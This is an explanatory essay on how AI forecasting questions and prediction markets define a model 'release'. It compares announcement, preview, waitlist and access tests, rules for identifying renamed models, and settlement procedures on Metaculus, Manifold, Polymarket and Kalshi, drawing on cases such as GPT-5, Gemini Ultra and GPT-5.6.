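# What counts as a model "release" in AI forecasting questions and markets

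## How a release question is written and who settles it

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are websites where people estimate the chances of future events or bet on them. All four carry questions about artificial intelligence, and a recurring kind is the release question, which is about whether a developer such as OpenAI will release a certain model by a certain date. Each question has written rules, called resolution criteria, that determine which events make it settle Yes, No or on a given date. The outcome can depend heavily on these rules because "release" can mean several things.

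A developer may introduce a model in stages. In an announcement, it tells the public that the model exists or is coming. In a demo, it shows the model working, but nobody outside can use it yet. A limited preview is open only to selected users or organisations; market rules usually call this a closed beta or private access. An open beta is an unfinished version that anyone may try. An open rolling waitlist is a queue that anyone may join, from which the developer admits users over time. Developers also sell access through an API (a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model) or a subscription to a chat product. General availability (GA) is the stage at which the developer offers the model as a finished product, after any preview.

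These stages can fall on different dates. A developer might announce a model on 1 March, admit fifty companies on 10 March, open a waitlist on 28 March, start selling API access on 9 April and declare general availability in June. Whether it released the model by 31 March depends on which stage counts as the release.

### Forecasts, contracts and prices

On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a question by entering a probability. The site combines the entries into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Forecasters don't bet money on their answers, though some tournaments offer prizes.

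Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No. Suppose a $1 contract is priced at *p* dollars and a trader puts the chance of Yes at *q*. The expected profit from buying it is *q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*, so buying makes sense when *q* is above *p* and selling when it is below. Trading therefore pulls the price towards the traders' collective estimate, which is why Manifold tells its users to read share prices as probabilities. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%, apart from the effects of fees and the cost of tying up money.

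A release contract pays when somebody settles it as Yes, so its price reflects the chance of that settlement. If traders expect a strict or mistaken reading of the rules, the price will reflect that too. A low price may mean that few people expect the model soon, or that many expect a launch that won't qualify.

### The five components of a release rule

Polymarket's 2025 contract on GPT-5, then OpenAI's next major model, drew about 2,500 traders and $2 million in volume. Struct, a site that republishes Polymarket's trading data, keeps a copy of the rule. It has five components:

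1. The event. The contract settles Yes if OpenAI makes GPT-5 available to the general public, and No otherwise. OpenAI must also clearly define the release and publicly announce it as open to the general public.
2. The access test, which fixes who must be able to use the model. GPT-5 has to be "publicly accessible, including via open beta or open rolling waitlist signups". Private access of any kind, such as a closed beta, falls short.
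3. The identity test, which fixes which model counts. A product explicitly named GPT-5 qualifies, and the rule gives "ChatGPT-5o" as an example of a name that would pass. So does a product recognised as the successor to GPT-4, on the pattern of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A product labelled GPT-4.5 or similar does not.
4. The source of evidence. Official information from OpenAI comes first, with a consensus of credible reporting as a further check.
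5. The deadline, 11:59 PM Eastern Time on 31 July 2025.

A launch has to meet every condition. If OpenAI had quietly switched GPT-5 on for every user and published nothing, it would have met the access condition, but the launch would still not have counted. Polymarket also did not specify whose recognition matters under the successor clause. The evidence clause relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what it did. That is hard to avoid, because nobody else knows as well what OpenAI has opened to whom, but it means the company's wording in a launch post can affect whether traders win or lose money.

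The last trades in Struct's copy of the contract are at 0.1 cents for Yes and 99.9 cents for No, which implies a one-in-a-thousand chance of Yes. Polymarket also ran a "which date" version of the question, which Struct copied too. That version has no deadline and settles according to the release date, but the other four components are nearly identical in wording.

Whether a model meets a release deadline can depend on the time zone. Polymarket wrote Eastern Time into its rule, whereas Metaculus applies Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to any question that names no time zone. A model launched at 9 PM in New York on 31 July would meet a 31 July deadline in Eastern Time but miss the same deadline in UTC by an hour.

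### Who decides

On Manifold, where people trade in play money, a question's author settles it. The site's founders, James, Stephen and Austin, advertised this as a difference from existing markets, which they said focused heavily on objective criteria. However, Manifold's guidance for moderators allows a moderator to settle an obvious case if the author has been inactive for two weeks or has ignored a reminder for a day. If the author is absent and the criteria are hard to interpret, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation; otherwise, they cancel the question as N/A. Moderators may also reverse an author's decision if everyone agrees it is wrong, but a poor decision that someone could still defend generally stands.

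That arrangement suits casual questions better than contested ones. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that the average Manifold question is badly underspecified, but said many people would never write a question if they had to match the precision of Metaculus. The commenter added that strict criteria can also fail, when a technicality resolves a question in a way that most people think plainly contradicts what happened.

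Metaculus staff treat a question's criteria as "akin to a legal contract" and follow the written text wherever they can, because two careful readers who interpret a question differently cannot both be scored fairly. Only administrators can resolve a question, and the Metaculus competition rules leave the final decision to the company's sole discretion. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question is defective, or when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Administrators might resolve a release question as Ambiguous if accounts conflict over whether the public could reach the model before midnight, and might annul one if the developer folded the model into another product in a way the question's author had never imagined.

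Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. Each contract names its source of information in advance, and under Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, Kalshi itself decides the outcome using that source and the contract's rules. Its markets team finalises the result, often within about three hours of the outcome being known, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*. Under the January 2025 edition of its rulebook, Kalshi may choose to refer harder cases, before settlement, to an Outcome Review Committee of three, at least two of them public directors. The committee then has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. If nobody can determine whether the event met the contract's terms, Kalshi may pay each side based on the last traded price. If Yes last traded at 10 cents, Yes holders would get 10 cents per contract and No holders 90.

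The same rulebook bars employees of a contract's source, and anyone who can influence the outcome, from trading. For a release contract, that should exclude any employee of the developer who has a say in the launch date.

Polymarket's international site lets outsiders settle questions through the UMA oracle, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA make the final decision if an outcome is disputed. According to Polymarket's current documentation, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector must post a bond of the same size. The first objection triggers a new proposal, and a second sends the matter to a debate of 24 to 48 hours on UMA's Discord chat server, followed by a vote of about 48 hours. A disputed contract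 takes four to six days in all. On Polymarket's separate US platform, staff settle the contracts themselves, as Shepstone (2026) explains in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

Votes are weighted by tokens held, so a large holder outweighs many small ones. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it can lose part of their stake. In theory, voters who cannot see each other's votes will report the truth because it is the answer others are most likely to give. This is plausible for clear questions, and by Shepstone's figures about 98.5% of contracts never reach a vote. When a question is unclear, voters have an incentive to guess how the biggest holders will vote.

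Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, relays a Bloomberg analysis in which nine wallets held roughly half of all the UMA tokens that had voted on Polymarket outcomes over three years. The nine had nearly always voted together and on the winning side. That record is consistent with a bloc that dictates results, but also with nine holders who judge well, since honest voters agree with one another too. Some influential voters also trade on Polymarket and vote on contracts in which they hold positions, which worries critics more. Shepstone estimated in early 2026 that a majority of UMA tokens would cost about $22 million, against some $330 million held on Polymarket. The estimate uses the token's market price, which anyone trying to buy half the supply would drive up, but the gap is large enough that a majority would still cost less than the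 amount held on Polymarket.

According to OpenZeppelin's security review, *UMA OOReporter Audit*, Polymarket's version 2 contracts now connect to a "managed" form of the oracle, which keeps the proposal and dispute sequence and adds an administrative layer.

Platforms can settle the same event differently when their question wording and procedures differ. During Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B came on stage, danced, and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether she would perform. Kalshi's rules excluded someone who merely danced in the background. Its staff judged the case ambiguous and paid the last traded price, which was 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket's rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets described her as having performed, so Yes holders received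 the full dollar. A trader who held Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket would have received $1 in total if the platforms had agreed, but received only 26 cents, while a trader with the opposite positions received $1.74.

### Clarifications and the Strategy dispute

No author foresees every way an event can unfold, so platforms sometimes add a note, called a clarification, to the criteria after forecasting has begun. Polymarket publishes its clarifications under the heading "Additional context" and expects UMA voters to take them into account. According to its documentation, a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question".

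A dispute over bitcoin tested that limit in 2026. Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, holds a large reserve of the currency, and Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether it would sell any. Each contract, known as a strike, had its own date. They shared a short rule that a contract would resolve Yes if the company sold any of its bitcoin by 11:59 PM Eastern Time on the date in the title.

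On 1 June the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The contract with the 31 May deadline was still open for trading, and the price of Yes rose to 81% within hours. Polymarket then added a note saying that neither the company, public transaction records, nor credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell to almost zero. Cross puts the size of the market at $175.2 million, but that figure is probably trading volume, which would overstate what people stood to lose. One trader reported losing $500,000.

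The 31 May strike settled No because of the added note, while the strikes for 30 June and 31 December settled Yes. Read literally, the original rule would have settled all three Yes, because a sale in the last week of May is a sale by each of those dates.

The losing traders complained that they had bet on a sale, and that the note turned the contract into a bet on the disclosure of a sale. One argued that if Polymarket had held the stricter reading all along, it would have closed the contract on 31 May, when no confirmation had appeared. Others objected that the note left UMA's voters little room to apply the original rule. According to an analysis cited by Shepstone, those voters had never overturned a Polymarket clarification. Two investors have since sued the platform over the No outcome, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026), a Turkish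 news report. A day later, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

Clarifications in general are easier to defend. Without them, whoever settles a question with a gap in its wording must pick a reading at the end or cancel. Metaculus permits them, and its policy sensibly treats them as fair soon after a question opens, when the criteria contradict each other, or when a note adds missing detail without much changing the meaning. The substance of Polymarket's note also has some merit. The original rule had no cut-off for evidence, so a No was never quite certain, since a company might reveal an old sale months later.

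Still, the timing is very hard to excuse. Polymarket supplied the missing cut-off after the deadline, the filing and the price move, and doing so reversed the likely winner. The cut-off was also strange. If a sale and its confirmation share the same deadline, a sale late on the final evening can hardly ever count. A grace period of a few days, written into the question at the start, would have given the No side its certainty while straying much less from the plain meaning of the words.

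The GPT-5 rule also had no separate cut-off for evidence. This was less likely to cause a dispute because the rule required OpenAI to announce the release publicly, and developers tend to announce a release at about the time access opens. Traders could still repeat the Strategy argument if a developer began admitting the public an hour before the deadline and reporters established only the next morning that ordinary users had got in.

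## Which stage counts: announcement, preview, waitlist or public access

Polymarket's 2025 rule on GPT-5 required some form of public access. Other questions use a different stage, and some require only an announcement. The choice of stage can change the release date by months.

### Rules that count an announcement

In 2024 Kalshi and Polymarket each had a contract on whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5 that year. The Manifold market *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?* reproduces both rules. Kalshi's contract paid Yes if OpenAI announced the "creation" of a large language model named GPT-5, while Polymarket's paid Yes if OpenAI did not announce the model's "completion" during the year. Both relied on official communications from OpenAI, and Polymarket specified that interviews with staff, including chief executive Sam Altman, would not be enough.

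In most announcements creation and completion would coincide, but a developer can finish a model's main training run months before it finishes adjusting and testing the model. Suppose OpenAI had written in November 2024 that it had trained GPT-5 and was starting safety tests. Kalshi would have had good grounds to pay Yes because the model existed, and Polymarket might also have paid Yes because the model was incomplete. Holding Yes on both would then have paid $2, and holding No on both would have paid nothing, although the two contracts were supposed to be opposites.

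Kalshi's own labels were also inconsistent. The headline was "ChatGPT-5 revealed this year?", while the line beneath it referred to whether GPT-5 "has been created before 2025". The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023), the US derivatives regulator's register, lists Kalshi's GPT-5 contract of April 2023 as "Will GPT-5 be released by date?" Someone who read only one of these labels could have thought the question was whether GPT-5 would be revealed, created or released, depending on which one they saw.

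The Manifold market was to settle Yes if the two contracts matched. One trader bet on No, citing the difference in verbs, but Manifold traders as a group put the chance of a match at 96%. The difference was never tested, because OpenAI had announced neither the creation nor the completion of GPT-5 by the time the market settled on 1 January 2025. Accrue's *GPT-5 not announced in 2024?*, a copy of the Polymarket contract's trading data, records that the contract paid Yes. Kalshi's rule called for No, which would be a match.

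Polymarket also ran an access contract for 2024, and Struct's copy already has the clause on open betas and waitlists. Readers can use an announcement contract and an access contract together to estimate the chance that a model has been announced but is still closed to the public on a given date. If nobody can use the model before its announcement, that chance equals the chance of an announcement by that date minus the chance of public access by then. If the chances by the end of the year were 30% for an announcement and 20% for access, there would be a 10% chance that the year ended with the model announced but not publicly available.

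Metaculus also has separate questions for announcement and public access. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened the day after GPT-4's launch, and *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024) followed a year later. Both resolved to 17:00 on 7 August 2025, because OpenAI announced the model and began opening it to ChatGPT users on the same day. The forecasters' last medians were 14 August for the announcement and 12 August for availability, which together imply that the public would get GPT-5 two days before OpenAI announced it. This is probably because different groups answered the two questions, since about 1,200 people forecast the announcement and only 113 forecast availability. Subtracting one forecast from the other to estimate the gap between announcement and access works well only if mostly the same people made both.

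An earlier Metaculus question, Barnett's (2021) *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?*, resolved as Ambiguous on 1 January 2023, about ten weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The median prediction of its 37 forecasters was 21 August 2022. The most likely explanation for the resolution is the "if" in the title. If the question's window closed at the end of 2022, an administrator would have had no way to tell whether GPT-4 had been created. OpenAI later said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the condition had been true for months, but few people outside the company knew it. This is a good reason for a rule to depend on what a developer publishes, as the 2024 contracts did, even if the verb in the rule is "create".

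### Models shown before they opened

The release date of Google's Gemini Ultra varies by about two months depending on which stage counts. Google announced the Gemini family on 6 December 2023, the date given in Manifold's *Did Google intentionally announce Gemini Ultra in a state barely outperforming GPT-4*. That day it put the smaller Gemini Pro into its chatbot, Bard, and a week later it gave developers access to Pro through an API. Ultra, the largest version, went at first only to selected customers, developers and safety testers. The public could use it from 8 February 2024 through a paid subscription called Gemini Advanced.

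In a Polymarket contract copied by Struct, traders bet on whether Google would release Gemini Ultra by 31 January 2024. Counting the announcement would have dated the release to 6 December 2023, and counting limited previews would have dated it to the same month. Polymarket counted only a release that the public could use, so Ultra missed the deadline by eight days. The contract's examples of public access were developers, public sign-ups and Bard. The word "developers" was careless, because some developers did have early access, but as an example of public access it doesn't cover a hand-picked group.

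A casual reader who heard in December that Gemini was now running in Bard could easily have mistaken Gemini Pro's launch for Ultra's. It is harder to establish whether traders made the same mistake. Yes traded at 62 to 68 cents before falling to 1 cent, in a market with only 22 traders. Confusion with Pro might explain the high prices, but so might optimism, since Google had promised Ultra for early 2024. The contract specified the version. A question about "Gemini" alone would have been much more awkward to resolve, because Pro's launch would have met the wording while many forecasters had the flagship in mind.

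OpenAI has left longer gaps between showing something and opening it:

| What OpenAI showed | First shown | Access for ordinary subscribers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, a video generator | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 days |
| GPT-4o's advanced voice mode | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 | 134 days |
| o3, a reasoning model | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |

GPT-4o was already answering in text on the day OpenAI demonstrated its voice mode, so it was unclear whether the model counted as released. Kalshi (2024), which had accepted GPT-4o as the model described in its GPT-4.5 contract, ruled that OpenAI had released it on 13 May "even if not all of its features are readily available yet". That seems right for a question about the model, though a question about the voice mode would have needed the September date.

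The gap between o3's announcement and its public access affected the design of a later Manifold question, *When will OpenAI announce o4?* That question counts an official announcement if it includes information about the model's capabilities. Its author explained that the same test applied to o3 would have resolved "before January 2025" to Yes. A test based on public access would have given April 2025.

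Private demonstrations are even weaker evidence of a release. In 2024 Business Insider reported that some of OpenAI's business customers had seen a version of GPT-5 and that a launch was likely that summer. Manifold's market *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* resolved No on 1 September.

### Degrees of access

If a question counts only access, its rules still need to define how much access is enough. Two Manifold markets on GPT-5 did this in unusual detail. *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5* required a broad, official release, either free or at a reasonable cost. *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* belonged to a monthly series that required access in at least four of nine named countries. Most of the hard cases resolve differently under these rules than under those of the real-money markets.

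Polymarket treats an open rolling waitlist as public access. Manifold's nine-country series required that, if OpenAI was still restricting access at the deadline, most of the accounts that had been paying for its premium plan a week earlier could use the model. Suppose OpenAI opened a rolling waitlist on 20 December and had admitted a tenth of its premium subscribers by a deadline at the end of the month. The question would resolve Yes under Polymarket's wording and No under Manifold's. Manifold's threshold is closer to what most people mean by a release, but it is harder to verify, because only OpenAI knows what share of its subscribers has access, while anyone can check whether a sign-up page exists.

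Developers sometimes sell a model through an API before they add it to a chat product, and many rules don't cover this case. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?* covered it by accepting access through ChatGPT, the API or any other official OpenAI platform. The nine-country series required the model to be open to "any consumer willing to pay". An API open to anyone with a payment card arguably meets that condition, though few consumers would know how to use it.

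Whether a model counts as released can also depend on the price of access. In February 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 first to ChatGPT users on its $200-a-month Pro plan, and only later to those on the $20 Plus plan. Kalshi's general terms for such contracts, *MODELRELEASE*, count a release to only some paid members. The broad-release market on Manifold gave a Plus membership as its example of a reasonable cost, so it is unclear whether a plan at ten times the price qualifies. The nine-country series doesn't settle the question either. Anyone willing to pay $200 could use the model, but if a reader treats Pro-only access as a restriction, the model has to reach a majority of paying accounts, most of which would be on the cheaper plan.

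Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI tested chatbots there under "gpt2" names before it launched GPT-4o. Visitors could use them for free, so access was in one sense very broad, but the chatbots had no official name, no announcement and no assurance that they would still be available the next day. The broad-release market explicitly excluded such trials. Kalshi's terms for GPT-4.5, filed by its head of markets (Sottile, 2024, *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing*), did not exclude them, and count "a beta or test version" without requiring it to be an open one. If OpenAI confirmed at launch that an earlier anonymous chatbot had been the same model, a trader could argue under those terms that the release had happened weeks before.

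Access through a partner raises a similar problem. The broad-release market excluded previews like the one Microsoft offered of GPT-4 on Azure, its cloud-computing service, while the o4 market accepted an announcement by an official partner of OpenAI. Both rules make sense, because Microsoft is well placed to confirm that a model exists, but a preview for its cloud customers is weak evidence that everyone else can use it.

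The nine countries in Manifold's series were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India, Canada, Australia, Germany and Italy. A launch in the United States alone would not count as a release, but one that skipped all four European countries would, because five would remain. This is a sensible allowance for developers that delay European launches over regulation, even though people in those four countries couldn't use the model.

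Even a model labelled "general availability" (GA) may not be available to everyone yet. OpenAI marked GPT-6.1 Terra as GA on 26 October 2026 in *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), the Arabic edition of its release notes, but told subscribers that they could use it as it reached their accounts. The label can also give a model a second release date. A Polymarket rule on Google's next flagship reasoning model, copied by Struct, counts models that Google has newly made generally available, and gives "Gemini 3.1 GA" as an example. The public might have been using such a model in preview for weeks.

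### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In summer 2026 the US government's involvement split the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 into two stages. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Fortune (2026), told federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna.

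Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were in the preview and that the government had approved their participation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) reported that officials approved each early customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government and was starting small at the government's request. This difference doesn't affect an access test, because the public could not use the model on either account.

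Polymarket had a series of contracts on GPT-5.6, each for a single calendar date. The rule in Struct's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* kept Polymarket's usual exclusion of private access and listed credible reporting as a second source of evidence. Axios's headline used the word "releases", but that is a weak basis for arguing that the press confirmed a release on 26 June. Axios itself called the launch a limited preview, and reporting can only help establish whether an event met the rule's definition, not replace that definition.

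In a series of single-date contracts, a low price for one date is compatible with a high chance of release on an earlier one, because only one date can win. On Orrery, a site that tracks such markets, *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* listed the 9 July contract as live, while *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 17, 2026?* gave a price of 1 cent for the 17 July contract, which had not yet settled. That price did not mean that traders thought a release by 17 July was unlikely.

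OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after a review by the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave the time as 10 AM Pacific, which is 1 PM in the Eastern Time that Polymarket uses. Polymarket's rule therefore dates the release to 9 July, 13 days later than a rule based on the announcement would. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) lists ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex, the API and GitHub Copilot as available with the model from that day. Access was still uneven, as ndurner, a blogger with a European account, describes in *GPT 5.6 release*. The blogger could not yet reach the model through OpenAI's own API and had to use OpenRouter, which resells access to many models.

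The June preview would have been harder to classify under Kalshi's general terms. They exclude a closed beta but accept a release to only some paid members, and a preview for twenty companies that pay OpenAI could fit either description. It is better read as a closed beta, because no outsider could have bought access in June. Kalshi's older GPT-4.5 terms counted beta versions and did not exclude closed ones, so a preview like this would have had a much stronger case for counting as a release under them.

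### Choosing between the tests

An announcement is easy to date because it is usually a single public document with a time on it, and nobody has to establish which accounts had access at that time. It can also be the better measure of what AI systems can do, as opposed to who can use them. OpenAI published o3's test results four months before it made the model available, and the 13-day gap between GPT-5.6's two stages was due more to the government than to the model's abilities.

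Announcement is a weak test because a developer can meet it so easily. A company can announce a model early to upstage a rival or reassure investors, then take as long as it likes to deliver. Requiring details of the model's capabilities, as the o4 market did, helps somewhat, but the developer chooses which results to publish, and the product may change before outsiders can check them. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which had tested both versions, that the o3 it made available in April 2025 was different from the one it had shown the previous December.

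Access is more closely tied than an announcement to most of the effects that make a release matter. People can't build a business on a model, misuse it or lose work to it until it is available. Access is also harder to fake, because outsiders can try the model. But any threshold for access is partly arbitrary, and a more exact threshold is often harder to verify, as with Manifold's threshold of a majority of paying accounts.

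For most questions, a good compromise is to count a model as released if an ordinary person could sign up, pay a normal price and use it that day. Polymarket's standard wording comes close, but it also counts a model with an open waitlist. A developer could put up a sign-up form on the last evening, with hardly more effort than an announcement, and admit almost nobody for a month. A question writer could prevent this by requiring that some people from the open waitlist had access by the deadline, which reporters could confirm by asking them.

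## Which model counts when names change

Question writers usually identify a future model by its expected name, but developers often settle on names late. In 2024 Altman said he wasn't sure that OpenAI would call its next flagship GPT-5. By then several platforms already had questions about "GPT-5", and each needed a rule for identifying the model if its name changed.

### Three kinds of identity test

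Under an exact-name rule, only a model with the stated name counts. Kalshi's 2024 contract, as reproduced on Manifold, required a new large language model named GPT-5. A model with another name, "such as GPT-4.9999", would not qualify, and neither would a "spiritual successor of GPT-4".

A successor rule also accepts a differently named model that people recognise as the next in the series. Polymarket's 2024 contract, which Manifold reproduces, accepted a model that succeeded GPT-4 the way GPT-4 succeeded GPT-3, but not "GPT-4.5 or such products". A year earlier, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* allowed another name if the new model was a successor "as opposed to an update". GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3 and was far more capable, but neither rule specified how much of that gap in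 time or capability a successor had to match.

An expectation rule applies to the model people are waiting for. Manifold's broad-release market accepted the model "everyone has been expecting to be called GPT-5" under any name, provided that Altman or OpenAI made clear that it was that model. If they left it unclear, only a model named GPT-5 would count.

Some authors mixed these approaches. In Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?*, another name counted only if OpenAI had abandoned its numbering and would clearly never release a GPT-5. When a trader asked about a possible "GPT-Orion", the author pointed to that condition. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* required OpenAI's staff to consistently call the model GPT-6.

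### GPT-4.5 and the name GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025, and a forecaster had good reasons to see it as the next generation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it "our largest and best model for chat yet". In December 2024, TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported that GPT-5 was code-named Orion. Two weeks before the launch, Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 was "the model we called Orion internally". Two former employees told Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never improved as much across the board as that name would have implied.

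There were also good reasons to accept the name GPT-4.5 rather than count the model as GPT-5. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". It scored 71.4% on GPQA, a science test, well above GPT-4o's 53.6% but below the 79.7% of o3-mini, OpenAI's earlier small reasoning model. On AIME 2024, a mathematics test, it scored 36.7% and o3-mini scored 87.3%. By some forecasters' rule of thumb, a full step in the GPT series took about a hundred times as much training computation, and GPT-4.5 had used roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. Altman had also said that a separate GPT-5 would follow in "weeks/months" and would combine quick answers with step-by-step reasoning.

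GPT-4.5 did not count as GPT-5 under any of the three kinds of rule. It had the wrong name for an exact-name rule, and Polymarket explicitly excluded it in its 2024 and 2025 GPT-5 contracts. GPT-4.5 also failed Manifold's expectation rule, because Altman had said GPT-5 was still to come. That market was still open in July 2025, when traders put the chance of a release before September at 75%. On Metaculus, H559's question on the announcement of GPT-5 resolved to August, not February. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) opened the day GPT-4.5 launched and resolved Yes on 8 August.

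Questions about GPT-4.5 itself also needed a rule for which model counted. Kalshi (2024) filed a separate contract on the model's release in January 2024, more than a year before the launch. Manifold's *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?* allowed minor changes to the name. "GPT4.5o" would count, and so would "Orion" if OpenAI still referred to the model as GPT-4.5.

Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* opened in June 2024, after OpenAI announced that it was training a new frontier model. To avoid depending on names, the market's creator defined "gpt-4.5" as, ideally, whatever came out of that training run, even if OpenAI called it "gpt-5" or "gpt-next". In September OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. One trader argued that it might count, and noted that its price came to exactly $30 under the market's formula, on the border between two answers. The creator rejected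 it because they understood o1 to be GPT-4o with further training, not a new base model.

By February 2025 the author doubted that OpenAI would ever sell Orion directly and leaned towards using o3's price instead, guessing that o3 was based on Orion. Altman's post about GPT-4.5 made that unnecessary. OpenAI charged $75 per million tokens (small chunks of text) of input and $150 per million of output. The formula counted input twice, which gave (2 × 75 + 150) / 3 = $100, again exactly on the border between two brackets. The author resolved the market to $100–$300, and a trader who had expected $100 to fall in the bracket below complained. OpenAI's marketing could not affect how this market resolved, but the author had to guess at facts about training that only OpenAI knew.

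### If OpenAI had renamed GPT-5

The rules never had to diverge over GPT-5, because OpenAI used the expected name on 7 August 2025. Suppose it had released the same model that day as "GPT-4.9" or "ChatGPT One". The likely outcomes depend on the name and on what OpenAI said about it:

| Rule | "GPT-4.9"; OpenAI confirms it is the expected GPT-5 | "ChatGPT One"; OpenAI confirms this and ends the numbering | "ChatGPT One"; OpenAI does not explain |
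|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name (Kalshi) | No | No | No |
| Successor (Polymarket) | Probably No | Probably Yes | Open to dispute |
| Expectation (Manifold) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other name only if numbering ends (Manifold) | No | Yes | Open to dispute |

Two parts of Polymarket's rule would have conflicted for a model named "GPT-4.9". The model might have been a true successor to GPT-4, but its name would have resembled the excluded "GPT-4.5". The exclusion would probably have applied, since it is the more specific part.

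If OpenAI had offered no explanation for "ChatGPT One", Polymarket's traders would have had to argue about whether it was a successor. Those holding Yes could have cited the 88.4% that OpenAI reported on GPQA for the model's most powerful version, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4.5. In response, No holders could have argued that combining quick and reasoning models in one product is a different kind of step from the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

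The expectation rule has a gap too, because it doesn't specify when OpenAI has to confirm the model's identity. If OpenAI had confirmed it in October, Manifold's author would already have settled the option for a release before September as No, and would then have had to decide whether the release dated from August.

### Mini, coding and reasoning versions

Developers often sell one generation as several products, such as a cheap "mini" model, a coding model and a slower reasoning model. If the mini model is released first, a question about the numbered model may resolve months before the version most forecasters had in mind comes out. Even an exact-name rule needs a clause on which versions count. GPT-5.6 came as Sol, Terra and Luna, so a question writer had to decide whether the release of one was enough.

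In a Manifold question about the numbers OpenAI would use before adding a letter to them, the author ruled that a model could have "mini", "nano", "thinking", "codex" or "pro" in its name, but OpenAI had to officially designate it as a flagship. A "mini" version would therefore probably not count, despite its suffix being allowed. These rules make sense for a question about a company's leading model, but a mini version should be enough for a question about whether a new generation exists.

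### Gemini 3.2, Gemini 3.5 and the unnumbered flagship

In spring 2026 Google's latest series was Gemini 3.1, and Polymarket opened contracts on what would come next. BetaPoly's *Gemini 3.2 released by...?*, a copy of a contract opened on 30 April, accepted a product named Gemini 3.2 or a direct successor to Gemini 3.1 ("Gemini 3.2/3.3/3.4, etc."). Any variant counted, including the lightweight Flash and Flash-lite. The contract excluded a new generation such as Gemini 4, specialised models for images, video, music or robotics, and any existing preview that Google promoted to general availability, such as "Gemini 3.1 GA".

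People had found the name "Gemini 3.2 Flash" in API logs and app builds, and traders expected a launch at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Shortly before the conference opened, traders in Polymarket's *Gemini 3.2 released on...?* market gave 19 May a 91% chance. According to commentary on the market's page, the odds could shift if Google "rebrands the model before rollout".

On 19 May Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash. Willison's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model skipped preview and went straight to general availability, with access for everyone through the Gemini app. Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 19?* records that the contract for that date resolved Yes. The entry doesn't name the qualifying model, but it was almost certainly Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out on the right date, was open to the public and had a later version number in an accepted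 variant.

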